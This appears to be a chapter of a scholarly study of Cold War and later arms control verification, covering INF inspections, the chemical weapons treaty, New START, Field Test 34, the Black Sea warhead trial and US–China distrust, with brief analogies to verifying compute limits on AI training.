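In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of longer-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections on each other's territory. Moscow refused the inspections. Coe and Vaynman show that American officials also had doubts, because Soviet inspectors checking re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might have learned about American warhead design. The officials decided that inspecting production was not in the American interest, but that they could not verify a freeze without it.

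The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to verify SALT I, which they signed in 1972. Satellites could count silos and missile submarines but could not reliably count the missiles themselves, so the negotiators fitted the agreement to what each side could see from outside and limited launchers.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes of the 1964 freeze proposal and SALT I to the arrival of spy satellites between the two negotiations. But American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960. After 1964, the pictures improved and Washington became more willing to rely on them. The military balance had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote, but by 1972 it had more land-based missile launchers. Moscow might therefore have rejected the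 1964 proposal even if satellites could have verified it perfectly.

Counting launchers also left a large gap, because during the 1970s both countries fitted several warheads to each missile. A country with 1,000 silos could triple its warheads this way without building another launcher.

### "Anytime, anywhere"

Satellites were much less useful for monitoring intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet SS-20 could hit targets across Europe, and the American Pershing II could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes. Both used mobile launchers, which crews could move at night and hide. Verifying a ban required inspectors, because each government needed to know that the other had destroyed its existing missiles and was not making new ones.

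The Soviet Union had long resisted inspection on its own territory, though apparently not on principle. In 1959 it accepted on-site inspections in Antarctica, where it had few military secrets to protect. In the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", meaning almost unrestricted access to any facility connected with missiles. Soviet officials believed the real purpose was to discover the strengths and weaknesses of their weapons. They also had reason to doubt the offer was serious. According to Coe and Vaynman, Washington sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe to accept itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse and wanted the moral high ground.

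Moscow's position changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him. The discussion concerned conventional forces, but that autumn Gorbachev's advisers began preparing proposals for inspecting missile factories. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that Soviet resistance to inspection had basically been an effort to hide weaknesses. Inspections would also help Gorbachev find out what his own military industry was doing.

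Coe and Vaynman interpret these weaknesses as a greater threat to Soviet officers' careers than to Soviet security. The two are hard to separate, since an attacker would want to know which divisions are disorganised. The British Admiralty had treated its own weakness as a serious military secret. The Politburo may have decided that exposure was worth the risk at a time when it did not expect an attack.

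By 1987 the Soviet offers on verification went further than the American ones. In April, Gorbachev proposed highly intrusive verification to US Secretary of State George Shultz. Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet delegation, said the Americans wanted to send inspectors only to the factory gates, while Moscow would let them inside. Some of these offers were probably bluffs, but the advisers' papers show that Moscow was seriously considering inspections.

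American officials had to consider the prospect of Soviet inspectors at American plants, close to stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial processes. Taken literally, "anytime, anywhere" inspections would have let the inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory, and critics called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection altogether. In November 1987, less than a month before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was signed, the two governments had settled its limits but were still arguing about verification, including which American sites to exempt.

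Coe and Vaynman divide the INF talks into two rounds. In their account, the danger of exposing secrets blocked agreement between 1980 and 1983, but by 1987 both sides judged that danger to be mild. They place the demand for "anytime, anywhere" access in the first round, but their sources for it are mainly articles from 1987. Most of their evidence of American alarm also dates from 1987 or 1988.

Inspection probably had little to do with the failure of the first round, which had more obvious problems. In 1982 Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise on the number of missiles, but neither government would accept it. The Soviet delegation walked out the following year when American missiles began to arrive in Europe. The events of 1987 are better evidence for the trade-off, because Washington abandoned its demand once Moscow seemed likely to agree.

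### The scanner at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, required both countries to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles and some shorter-range ones. Inspectors checked each side's declared inventory, watched missiles being destroyed and confirmed that sites had closed. They could also make a limited number of short-notice visits to agreed sites. Each side could keep inspectors permanently at the gates of one factory in the other country.

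The Soviet factory at Votkinsk was particularly difficult to deal with because it had made the banned SS-20 and would go on making the SS-25, a permitted longer-range missile that looked similar from the outside. If inspectors had opened every canister leaving the plant, they would have learned far more about the SS-25 than Moscow would accept, and Washington would not have wanted Soviet inspectors to do the same at an American plant.

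The two missiles had the same first stage, but their second stages differed slightly in size. American engineers at Sandia National Laboratories developed a scanner, later called CargoScan, that used X-rays to measure the second stage through the closed canister. It showed whether the missile inside was an SS-20 and revealed little else about it.

American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, such as a missile built in a secret factory, which would never pass through the scanner. They accepted this because they thought the remaining monitoring was good enough and the risk to their own secrets much lower. The Soviet side remained wary and later complained that CargoScan had recorded images a few centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

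Negotiators on AI would need a similarly narrow measurement, perhaps one that showed how much computation a training run used but nothing about how the model worked. The INF negotiators had the advantage that banned and permitted missiles were different sizes, whereas a declared training run and an undeclared one may use identical chips in identical ways.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, but the treaty remained in force. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied this, and inspectors could not help settle the dispute because the inspections had ended. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

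### Challenge inspections under the chemical treaty

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention needed a way to check suspicious undeclared sites. In 1984 the Office of the Secretary of Defense supported "unimpeded" access to all military or government-owned facilities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected that the Soviet Union could then enter unrelated secret sites just by making a complaint. Coe and Vaynman quote their view that the United States should not propose anything it could not itself accept. The United States still demanded very broad access in the draft it presented in Geneva that year.

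As in the INF talks, the Soviet Union at first wanted inspections to be voluntary but began to give way in the mid-1980s. By 1991 the United States was asking for narrower access.

The final Chemical Weapons Convention made inspections hard to block but let the host limit what inspectors saw. A member state cannot veto a challenge inspection on its territory. The treaty organisation's 41-member executive council can stop one, but only if three-quarters of its members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The host can shield secrets unrelated to the convention under rules called managed access.

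This arrangement makes an outright refusal easier to interpret than it was in Iraq or North Korea. Under the convention, a host with unrelated secrets to protect can still admit the inspectors, so turning them away would be harder to explain innocently. Refusal would also breach the convention. If the inspectors are admitted, the dispute is about what the host has covered up, and an honest government and a violator could still behave in much the same way.

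No member state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although several governments have accused others of violations. Requesting one is risky. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host had time to clean up, the host can claim it has been cleared. It might also respond with a challenge of its own. Governments have also had less confrontational options. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to analyse samples instead of requesting an inspection in Russia.

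The procedure may still deter violations even if it is never used, but this is hard to establish. Governments rehearsed it in trial inspections, where nobody was accused of anything. It is still unknown whether managed access at a sensitive site would satisfy a suspicious government when the host was under real pressure.

### Why New START's inspections stopped

New START allowed the United States and Russia to each conduct 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host kept covered to conceal their design.

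These visits continued for nine years, until the two governments paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When Washington tried to restart them in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused, saying that sanctions and visa restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, complaining that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russia's nuclear bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. Russia said it would still stay within the treaty's numerical limits.

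The procedures themselves do not seem to have failed. In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia was violating New START by refusing to allow inspections or attend a meeting of the treaty's commission. It did not find that Russia had exceeded the treaty's numerical limits.

Putin's complaint can be read as a version of the trade-off. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the harm that access would do in a conflict is fixed, but a war can increase it, because details of a base become more valuable when it is under attack. This probably explains only part of what happened, because satellites could already photograph bombers on a runway and Russia had accepted the same visits for years. Russia may have stopped the inspections mainly to pressure Washington over Ukraine. If so, better protection for its secrets would not have brought the inspectors back.

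The treaty was also due to expire and could not be extended again, because the two governments had used its only permitted extension, of five years, in 2021. According to the Quincy Institute, Putin proposed in September 2025 that both countries observe the central limits for one more year. This would not have restored the inspections. Donald Trump told the *New York Times* in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires". The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) reports that he declined to take up Putin's proposal, and that his administration wants a multilateral approach involving China. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In IGCC's *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold* (2026), a podcast from a University of California research institute, the host described this as the end of decades of US–Russian cooperation on reducing nuclear weapons.

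### Vaynman's two routes to agreement

Political conflict ended the New START inspections, but political change can also help governments reach an agreement. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that arms control becomes more likely when a government is no longer sure what its rival wants. Such doubts often follow what she calls domestic political volatility, meaning significant political changes that could shift foreign policy. A new leader or a wave of protests may have this effect even if nobody can tell whether policy will improve.

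Vaynman describes uncertainty as a lack of confidence about whether the rival has a strong or weak incentive to cheat. Uncertainty is greatest when both seem equally likely. A government that was 90 per cent sure of one or the other becomes more uncertain as its estimate moves towards 50 per cent, though its best guess about the rival may stay the same.

Extending the earlier example about trust shows why this could lead to an agreement. Suppose again that a government gains 10 from mutual restraint and loses 30 if its rival secretly cheats, and that monitoring reduces this loss by giving earlier warning. The figures are invented and leave out the cost of monitoring.

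| Monitoring | Loss if the rival cheats | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 75% |
| Written reports | 20 | 67% |
| Intrusive inspection | 5 | 33% |

Vaynman describes two routes to agreement, which she calls hedging and risking. In hedging, a government that is 90 per cent confident that its rival will comply can rely on an informal understanding. If a change of leadership reduces its confidence to 70 per cent, it will want a formal agreement, but written reports will be enough. In risking, a government starts out only 10 per cent confident and will not agree to anything. If its confidence rises to 40 per cent, it still thinks the rival will probably cheat, but intrusive inspection makes the risk acceptable.

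The reference agreement would probably require each government to take a risk, since each suspects that the other would exploit its restraint. On this argument, each could sign without trusting the other, as long as it became less sure that the other would cheat and had inspections good enough to limit its losses if it did.

### What the data show

Vaynman has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She defines arms control broadly, including bans on whole classes of weapons, demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles. The statistical tests in Vaynman (2014), the doctoral dissertation on which the book builds, cover agreements from 1816 to 2007.

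She classifies agreements by the information they require states to provide. Some require none. Others rely on each state's reports and notifications about itself, which she counts as low monitoring. High monitoring includes observation and on-site inspection. She measures volatility in two ways, by changes in the cabinet or chief executive and by demonstrations, riots or strikes.

Vaynman then compares pairs of states that signed agreements with pairs that did not. She tests whether volatility makes an agreement more likely using logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome vary with several factors at once. She uses related models to test whether volatility affects the level of monitoring.

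Both kinds of volatility were associated with a higher likelihood of agreement after Vaynman controlled for other influences. Their effect on monitoring depended on the states' earlier relationship, as she had predicted. States that had been fairly cooperative tended to reach agreements with little monitoring, while strong competitors tended to reach agreements with intrusive monitoring.

An agreement can become more likely and still be very unlikely. If a pair of rivals normally had a 1 per cent chance of reaching an agreement in a given year, and a new leader doubled it, they would still have a 98 per cent chance of failing that year. Cabinet changes are also common, especially in democracies, so a negotiator who waited for one would probably see it soon but would usually still not get an agreement.

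### Two explanations of the INF Treaty

Vaynman's main case study is the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, President Reagan and his senior officials met in his Miami hotel room to discuss the unfinished draft, with the level of verification first on their list. According to Vaynman, they argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers had noted Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the midterm elections. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders wondered whether these pressures had made Washington serious about restraint, but acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce.

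In her view, these doubts probably made the treaty possible. American officials had been fairly sure that the Soviet Union would cheat. Gorbachev's arrival made them less sure, so an agreement with intrusive inspections became worth trying. In her earlier article with Coe, the decisive change was that inspections seemed less dangerous than before.

The two explanations are compatible, since governments might need both a reason to take the risk and a safe enough way to inspect. But they differ on whether a scanner would have helped in 1983. An earlier scanner might have led to an earlier treaty if the danger to secrets was the main obstacle, but it would probably have gone unused if Washington was convinced that Moscow would cheat. The Pentagon asked Sandia for ways to monitor factory exits in late 1983, but the laboratory began to focus on specific designs only in 1986, after Gorbachev had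 come to power. This timing slightly favours Vaynman's later explanation, though the delay may have had other causes.

Vaynman's argument has its own difficulty. The Soviet Union changed leaders three times between November 1982 and March 1985, but only Gorbachev's arrival led to a treaty. The talks collapsed under Yuri Andropov, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, died before the negotiations had made much progress. Gorbachev did more than create uncertainty. He accepted inspections and agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Vaynman also considers the possibility that the treaty served to reassure Washington about Soviet intentions. Reassurance seems at least as important as uncertainty, and it depends on who the new leader was and what he did.

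### How the choice of cases matters

Coe and Vaynman say the Cold War offered too many possible bargains to examine them all, so they compare two pairs of negotiations, the 1964 freeze proposal with SALT I and the two rounds of INF talks. Each pair contains a failure followed by a success on a similar subject, which makes the two easier to compare. But they knew the outcomes when they chose the cases, and other things also changed between each failure and success.

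The theory also needs testing on cases where inspection was fairly safe and governments still failed to agree. The end of New START may be one. The United States and Russia had accepted its inspections for years, so a severe threat to their secrets does not obviously explain why they let the treaty lapse without a replacement. The theory may therefore be better at identifying when inspection makes a deal impossible than at predicting when governments will reach one.

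Vaynman's statistical work partly avoids this problem because it includes pairs of states that did not sign anything. But a missing agreement can mean that talks failed or that nobody proposed any, and the difference matters for studying how negotiations over inspection break down. The cases she studies in detail also all ended in agreements. Besides INF, they are the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

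Changes of leadership have accompanied both failures and agreements. The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol six months after George W. Bush became president, and the talks on sampling in North Korea stalled during the transition to Barack Obama. The election of a new Iranian president in 2013 helped make the nuclear deal with Iran possible. Donald Trump, elected in 2016, withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

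## Field trials of inspection procedures

Negotiators have usually had to guess how much inspectors would detect and which secrets they would learn. Governments and scientists have staged inspections a few times to find out. In the most thorough trial, in 1967, the United States had its own military officers inspect its nuclear weapons.

### Real bombs and fakes

In the 1960s Washington offered to transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if Moscow transferred 40,000. Moscow objected that this was not disarmament, so in 1965 the United States proposed that both countries obtain the uranium by destroying nuclear weapons. Inspectors would have to be convinced that the weapons were real. The Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency already had a joint programme to test whether such ideas were feasible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Project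 CLOUD GAP* dates the programme to 1963. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the weapons plants, cooperated even though they doubted the value of a trial, according to the commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967).

Field Test 34 ran from June to October 1967 at four plants. It used 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, according to the final report, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The 26 inspectors, all but one of them serving officers, worked in teams of two or four. They examined each weapon and decided whether it was real. They did not see the plant workers take it apart, but they followed the resulting materials from plant to plant. Classification specialists went with them and noted every secret that came into view.

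Each higher level of access included everything allowed at the level below.

| Access to the weapons | Real weapons called real | Fakes called fake | Classified items exposed | Value to a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring and weighing the outside | 85% | 3% | 34 | 9 |
| Looking through access doors, Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 41 | 18 |
| Photographs, instruments that identify radioactive materials | 92% | 53% | 60 | 27 |
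| X-ray pictures | 95% | 62% | 112 | 97 |

The count of classified items covers all four plants. The last column averages the scores that anonymous weapons experts gave on a relative scale.

Inspectors were told to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for doubt. With the least access, they were right 48 per cent of the time. They would have scored 56 per cent by calling everything real, because ten of the 18 items in each batch were real weapons.

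These figures come close to measuring the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model. Looking through the access doors and using Geiger counters exposed seven more secrets, and the share of fakes that inspectors caught rose from 3 to 40 per cent. X-rays exposed 52 more secrets, but the share rose only from 53 to 62 per cent. X-rays may be more useful than this suggests. When specialists from the weapons laboratories judged the same objects on paper, X-rays raised their success at identifying fakes from 23 to 58 per cent. The specialists did not judge every weapon correctly until they had full details of its disassembly. The experts valued that information at 445, more than four times as much as the X-rays.

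The detection rates also depended on the planners' choice of fakes, and would have been much higher with cruder ones. The planners had designed three kinds to be detected at successively higher levels of access, and a fourth, a modified training warhead from an anti-aircraft missile, to pass every check.

### Secrets in the building

Inspectors learned many secrets from objects that nobody had thought to hide. They worked out the frequency of one weapon's radar by measuring an antenna on its surface. They deduced the dimensions of nuclear components from empty shipping containers, which were not themselves classified. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material in a work area, and laboratory analysis of it revealed another secret.

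The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that a purpose-built plant with standard tools, covered weapon surfaces and thorough cleaning would reduce the number of classified items exposed from 34 to one at the lowest level of access and from 60 to five at the third level. With X-rays, 59 would still be exposed. A host could therefore have made moderate access much safer without improving the instruments.

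The agency was still cautious and recommended letting inspectors see only the outside of the weapons if the United States wanted to protect its secrets, although it admitted that this would convince them of very little. It added that foreign experts might learn something useful even from unclassified features. The American inspectors had noticed only 56 per cent of the secrets in front of them, and a Soviet team could have included better specialists.

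### When the host owns the laboratory

Inspectors also had to check the purity and composition of the recovered uranium and plutonium in the plants' own laboratories, where technicians secretly switched materials or adjusted the instruments. The technicians tampered with 187 steps of the analysis, and the inspectors caught seven, mostly because of broken equipment or staff mistakes. In one case, a technician who did not know about the deception mentioned in front of the inspectors that someone had changed part of an instrument the night before. Three professional scientists then repeated the uranium tests and caught none of 12 attempts to deceive them.

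Specialists thought a host could make a sample appear to contain about 5 per cent more of the useful isotope, uranium-235, than it did. On a Soviet transfer of 40,000 kilograms, that would hide a shortfall of about 1,900 kilograms, enough for roughly 75 bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's usual yardstick of 25 kilograms per bomb.

Weighing everything that entered and left the plants did little to show whether the host had kept nuclear material. The largest discrepancy, caused by careless weighing, was 800 pounds. This was about 3 per cent of the weight of a batch of weapons but equal to 93 per cent of the weight of the nuclear material in it, so a host could have kept almost all of that material without causing a larger discrepancy. The agency concluded that inspectors needed complete control of the laboratory.

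### Measuring each other's explosions

Field Test 34 involved no foreign inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union held their first large official trial together in 1988, for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They had signed the treaty in 1974 but had not yet ratified it because they disagreed about how to measure explosions.

One method was to estimate an explosion's size from distant seismic readings. These estimates were open to dispute because the same explosion produces stronger waves in some kinds of rock than in others. Washington preferred CORRTEX, which uses an electrical cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and a larger explosion crushes it faster. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, considered this method usable for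 verifying the treaty but more intrusive than seismology. It requires foreign technicians to work at the test site before the explosion.

Specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 and settled on a practical comparison, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The two governments agreed to design and conduct it at a summit that December, according to a White House statement from the Reagan Library (1988). Both teams measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

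On the day of the second explosion, the White House announced that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" and should allow Moscow to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The announcement came too early to rest on much analysis of the second test. In 1990, however, the two governments agreed on new verification rules that provided for both methods, and the treaty finally took effect.

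The experiment was easier than Field Test 34 because negotiators had already settled the limit, both teams knew when and where the explosions would happen, and neither host was trying to deceive its visitors. Its results could be used to compare the accuracy of the methods, but not to determine how well they would work against a government that was cheating.

In July 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up the first of three jointly staffed seismic stations around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. In 1963, Moscow had been willing to accept only three automatic stations in the whole country. The two organizations added three stations around the Nevada test site in April 1988. Cochran (2011) recalls in *The Black Sea Experiment* that they demonstrated the stations' sensitivity with chemical explosions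 of 10 and 20 tons.

### A warhead off Yalta

Cochran's group and the Soviet Academy then turned to nuclear-armed cruise missiles on ships. Moscow wanted to limit them and, in a reversal of the usual Cold War roles, offered inspection while Washington resisted it. The United States was ahead in deploying the missiles and argued that nobody could verify a limit. The US Navy also opposed any inspection of its ships. Fetter and von Hippel (1990), in *Measurements of Radiation from a Soviet Warhead*, connect the Navy's opposition with its policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons, which helped it avoid political trouble in foreign ports.

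On 5 July 1989 the Soviet Navy let American scientists place a radiation detector on a missile launcher aboard the cruiser *Slava*, about 70 centimetres from a nuclear warhead. Cochran heard second-hand that Mikhail Gorbachev had ordered this over the strenuous objections of Yuli Khariton, who ran a Soviet weapons laboratory. A KGB officer stood over the scientists to enforce a ten-minute limit, but they collected 24 minutes of data by adding time for setting up and calibrating the detector.

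A gamma-ray detector tested on a Soviet cruise-missile warhead identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, estimated that the detector would have worked from about four metres away, but that shielding could have hidden the warhead.

Soviet scientists detected a warhead from the air, using helicopters with neutron detectors. Two other Soviet instruments failed to detect it. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) reports the helicopter readings against a threshold set to distinguish a warhead from natural variations in background radiation. At 30 metres, the reading near the launcher was 6.9 neutrons a second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres it was 2.9 against 2.7, so the detectors were close to the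 limit of their range. Before the trial, one Soviet academician had claimed that detectors could find warheads from kilometres away.

Detection range has come up again in a dispute over an alleged Russian nuclear weapon in space. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) mentions the trial in discussing how anyone could prove that a satellite 1,200 miles up was carrying a warhead. A passive detector that barely works at 76 metres could not detect such a warhead from the ground.

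### What the visitors learned

Fetter and colleagues argued that their measurements had not revealed sensitive details of the warhead's design. Models with plutonium masses that differed by a factor of two fitted their data about equally well. They thought measurements from a few positions, lasting less than an hour, would be safe.

Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Cochran also reports being told that American weapons scientists at Livermore had worked out the general type of warhead by finding the best match in a library of their own designs. He did not think this harmed Soviet security, and the story is hearsay. But it points to a weakness in the first analysis, because how much a measurement reveals depends on what the inspector already knows. The university physicists had only simplified models, whereas a rival's weapons designers would have had real warhead designs.

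The trial also revealed information unrelated to counting missiles. A trace isotope showed that the Soviet Union had enriched uranium recovered from nuclear reactors. The Soviet team disclosed that it had used the helicopter system in 1978 and 1979 to look for nuclear weapons on American ships in the Mediterranean.

### Equipment that reports only yes or no

An information barrier is equipment that takes a sensitive measurement, compares it with a standard both sides have agreed on, and reports only yes or no, so the inspector never sees the raw reading. For a warhead, a detector inside a sealed box might check for plutonium and turn on a green light if it found enough. In their paper on the *Slava*, Fetter and colleagues suggested a simpler way to limit what inspectors see, using a detector that would record only the few narrow energy bands needed to identify the material. The missile scanner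 at Votkinsk, which measured one rocket stage through a closed canister, also limited what inspectors could see.

An information barrier's green light is useful only if the host knows that the box does not store or transmit the raw reading, and the inspectors know that nobody has rigged it. Field Test 34 gives reason to worry about rigging. Its inspectors missed 96 per cent of the deceptions, even though they could watch the host's technicians at work and some operated the instruments themselves. With an information barrier, they would see even less.

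Random selection offers some protection against tampering. Suppose the host supplies ten identical boxes and has rigged one. The inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart, which gives them a 90 per cent chance of dismantling the rigged box. But they still have to recognise the tampering. They also cannot take apart the box they used, because it might contain traces of the secret measurement.

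From 1996 to 2002, specialists from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on information barriers for nuclear material from weapons. No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead. A version for AI might report whether a training run had stayed below the compute threshold, but it would raise the same two doubts about the equipment.

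### The seismologists' rehearsals

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool seismic data. The group included members from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. Governments told it not to judge whether such a network would be good enough to verify a test ban, which kept it away from the political question that had divided the scientists of 1959.

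The group organised three large trials. In 1984 the participating countries exchanged basic measurements, such as the arrival times of seismic waves. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings. From January 1995, stations around the world sent data continuously to an experimental centre near Washington. The trials tested cooperation between governments as much as the instruments, because a network is of little use if countries send late or incompatible data.

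Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994, when the group had been working for 18 years, and finished in 1996. The treaty's monitoring network grew out of the third trial. The negotiators had a much firmer technical basis than their predecessors in 1958, but they still disagreed about on-site inspections. They eventually required each inspection to be approved by at least 30 members of a 51-member council. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and it is still not in force.

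### Whether trials lead to agreement

The events that followed the Black Sea trial give little support to the belief of its organiser, Cochran, that a demonstration in front of politicians and reporters has far more political effect than a scholarly report. Two months after the trial, American and Soviet officials set aside the question of ship-launched missiles so that the rest of the strategic arms talks could go on. That December, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected Cochran's suggestion that both navies store their tactical nuclear weapons on shore. One of Powell's reasons was that nobody had found an effective way to verify it.

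Powell had a point, since the trial had detected an unshielded warhead above deck in a known location. But in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush unilaterally ordered these weapons withdrawn from surface ships, and Gorbachev made a similar pledge eight days later. Once both leaders wanted the weapons off the ships, the difficulty of verification did not stop them, and they acted without a treaty or joint inspections.

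The 1988 experiment led to agreed rules, but the leaders had approved it for that purpose and the treaty's limit was already in place. It probably made a compromise easier because both sides could discuss the same explosions. Moscow could hold the Black Sea trial without Washington wanting a limit, since it was opening its own ship, but an agreement would have required both governments to want one. The seismologists' work suggests that technical preparation can be worthwhile long before both governments want a limit, if they are willing to keep paying for it.

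A trial like Field Test 34 does not need a rival's consent. The United States or China could stage one at its own data centres, with its own specialists acting as foreign inspectors, to learn before talks began how much access it could safely offer. It might also find, as the Americans did in 1967, that the access it considered safe would not convince anyone.

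## The US–China record and surveys of distrust

The United States and China have never signed a treaty limiting each other's weapons, so they have no shared experience of inspections like the experience Washington and Moscow gained after 1987. Accusations between them go back three decades, and few have been settled. Some support the fear that the other side cheats, and others support the fear that it would misuse access or misread the evidence.

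### A ship searched in 1993

In the summer of 1993 the United States said it had intelligence that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for Iran, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, ingredients for mustard gas and nerve agents. China denied it. The ship waited at sea for weeks before the governments agreed on a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials searched the cargo with Chinese representatives and American technical advisers present, and found neither chemical. Washington accepted the result but refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on information from several sources. China's foreign ministry demanded an apology and compensation.

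The American claim was wrong, and the search cleared China, as a good inspection should. But the mistake caused China delay and embarrassment, while the United States lost very little. It also gave Beijing a specific reason to doubt that American intelligence is an adequate basis for demanding an inspection. An agreement could make a government that requests an unfounded inspection pay the host's costs, though this would also discourage some justified requests.

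### Whose evidence counts

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began a few months later. China wanted the evidence for on-site inspections to come from the treaty's own monitoring network, though it did not reject inspections outright. It objected to requests based on national technical means, such as a country's own satellites and sensors. Few countries had advanced systems of this kind, and Chinese delegates argued that those few could use their information selectively or as a pretext. The United States wanted to be free to use whatever its own systems found.

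They also disagreed about how many members of the treaty's 51-member council should have to approve an inspection. A simple majority would be 26 votes, but China wanted two-thirds, or 34. The final text requires 30, halfway between the two. It also allows a state to cite information from its national technical means if it gathered that information in keeping with international law.

A similar argument would probably arise over the reference agreement. Beijing might insist that only records held by the joint secretariat could justify a request for managed access. Washington would object that those records would not show a hidden cluster. Requiring both governments to see the evidence first would protect China from another *Yinhe*, but an American agency that had learned of the cluster from a secret source might then say nothing.

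### The 2015 promise about hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. The agreement included a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for complaints, but no method for establishing who was behind an intrusion or what the stolen information was for.

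In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a steep fall in intrusions by groups based in China. The fall had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so other pressures must account for at least part of it. American officials later said the theft had continued or resumed. The US Trade Representative reached that conclusion in March 2018, and in December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a hacking campaign it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied involvement, and could also point to documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described American intelligence operations inside the networks of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

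American officials cite this episode as evidence that China breaks its word. It may be, but it says little about how China would behave under inspection, because the commitment was not subject to any. Whether an intrusion broke the commitment also depended on its purpose. A spy who copies the design of a jet engine may be serving an air force or a manufacturer, and the intrusion looks the same to the victim. The reference agreement avoids this problem by covering every training run above the threshold, whatever its purpose.

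### Unequal arsenals

Donald Trump has wanted nuclear arms talks with both China and Russia since his first term, but China has consistently refused. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Beijing says the other two should cut substantially before asking it to accept limits, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, said that China would happily join the next day if the United States was ready to come down to China's level.

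This is only partly convincing as a complaint about numbers. Under an equal ceiling of 1,500 warheads, for example, the United States would have to give up more than 3,500, while China could more than double its stockpile. American officials also say the gap is closing, and in 2024 the Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

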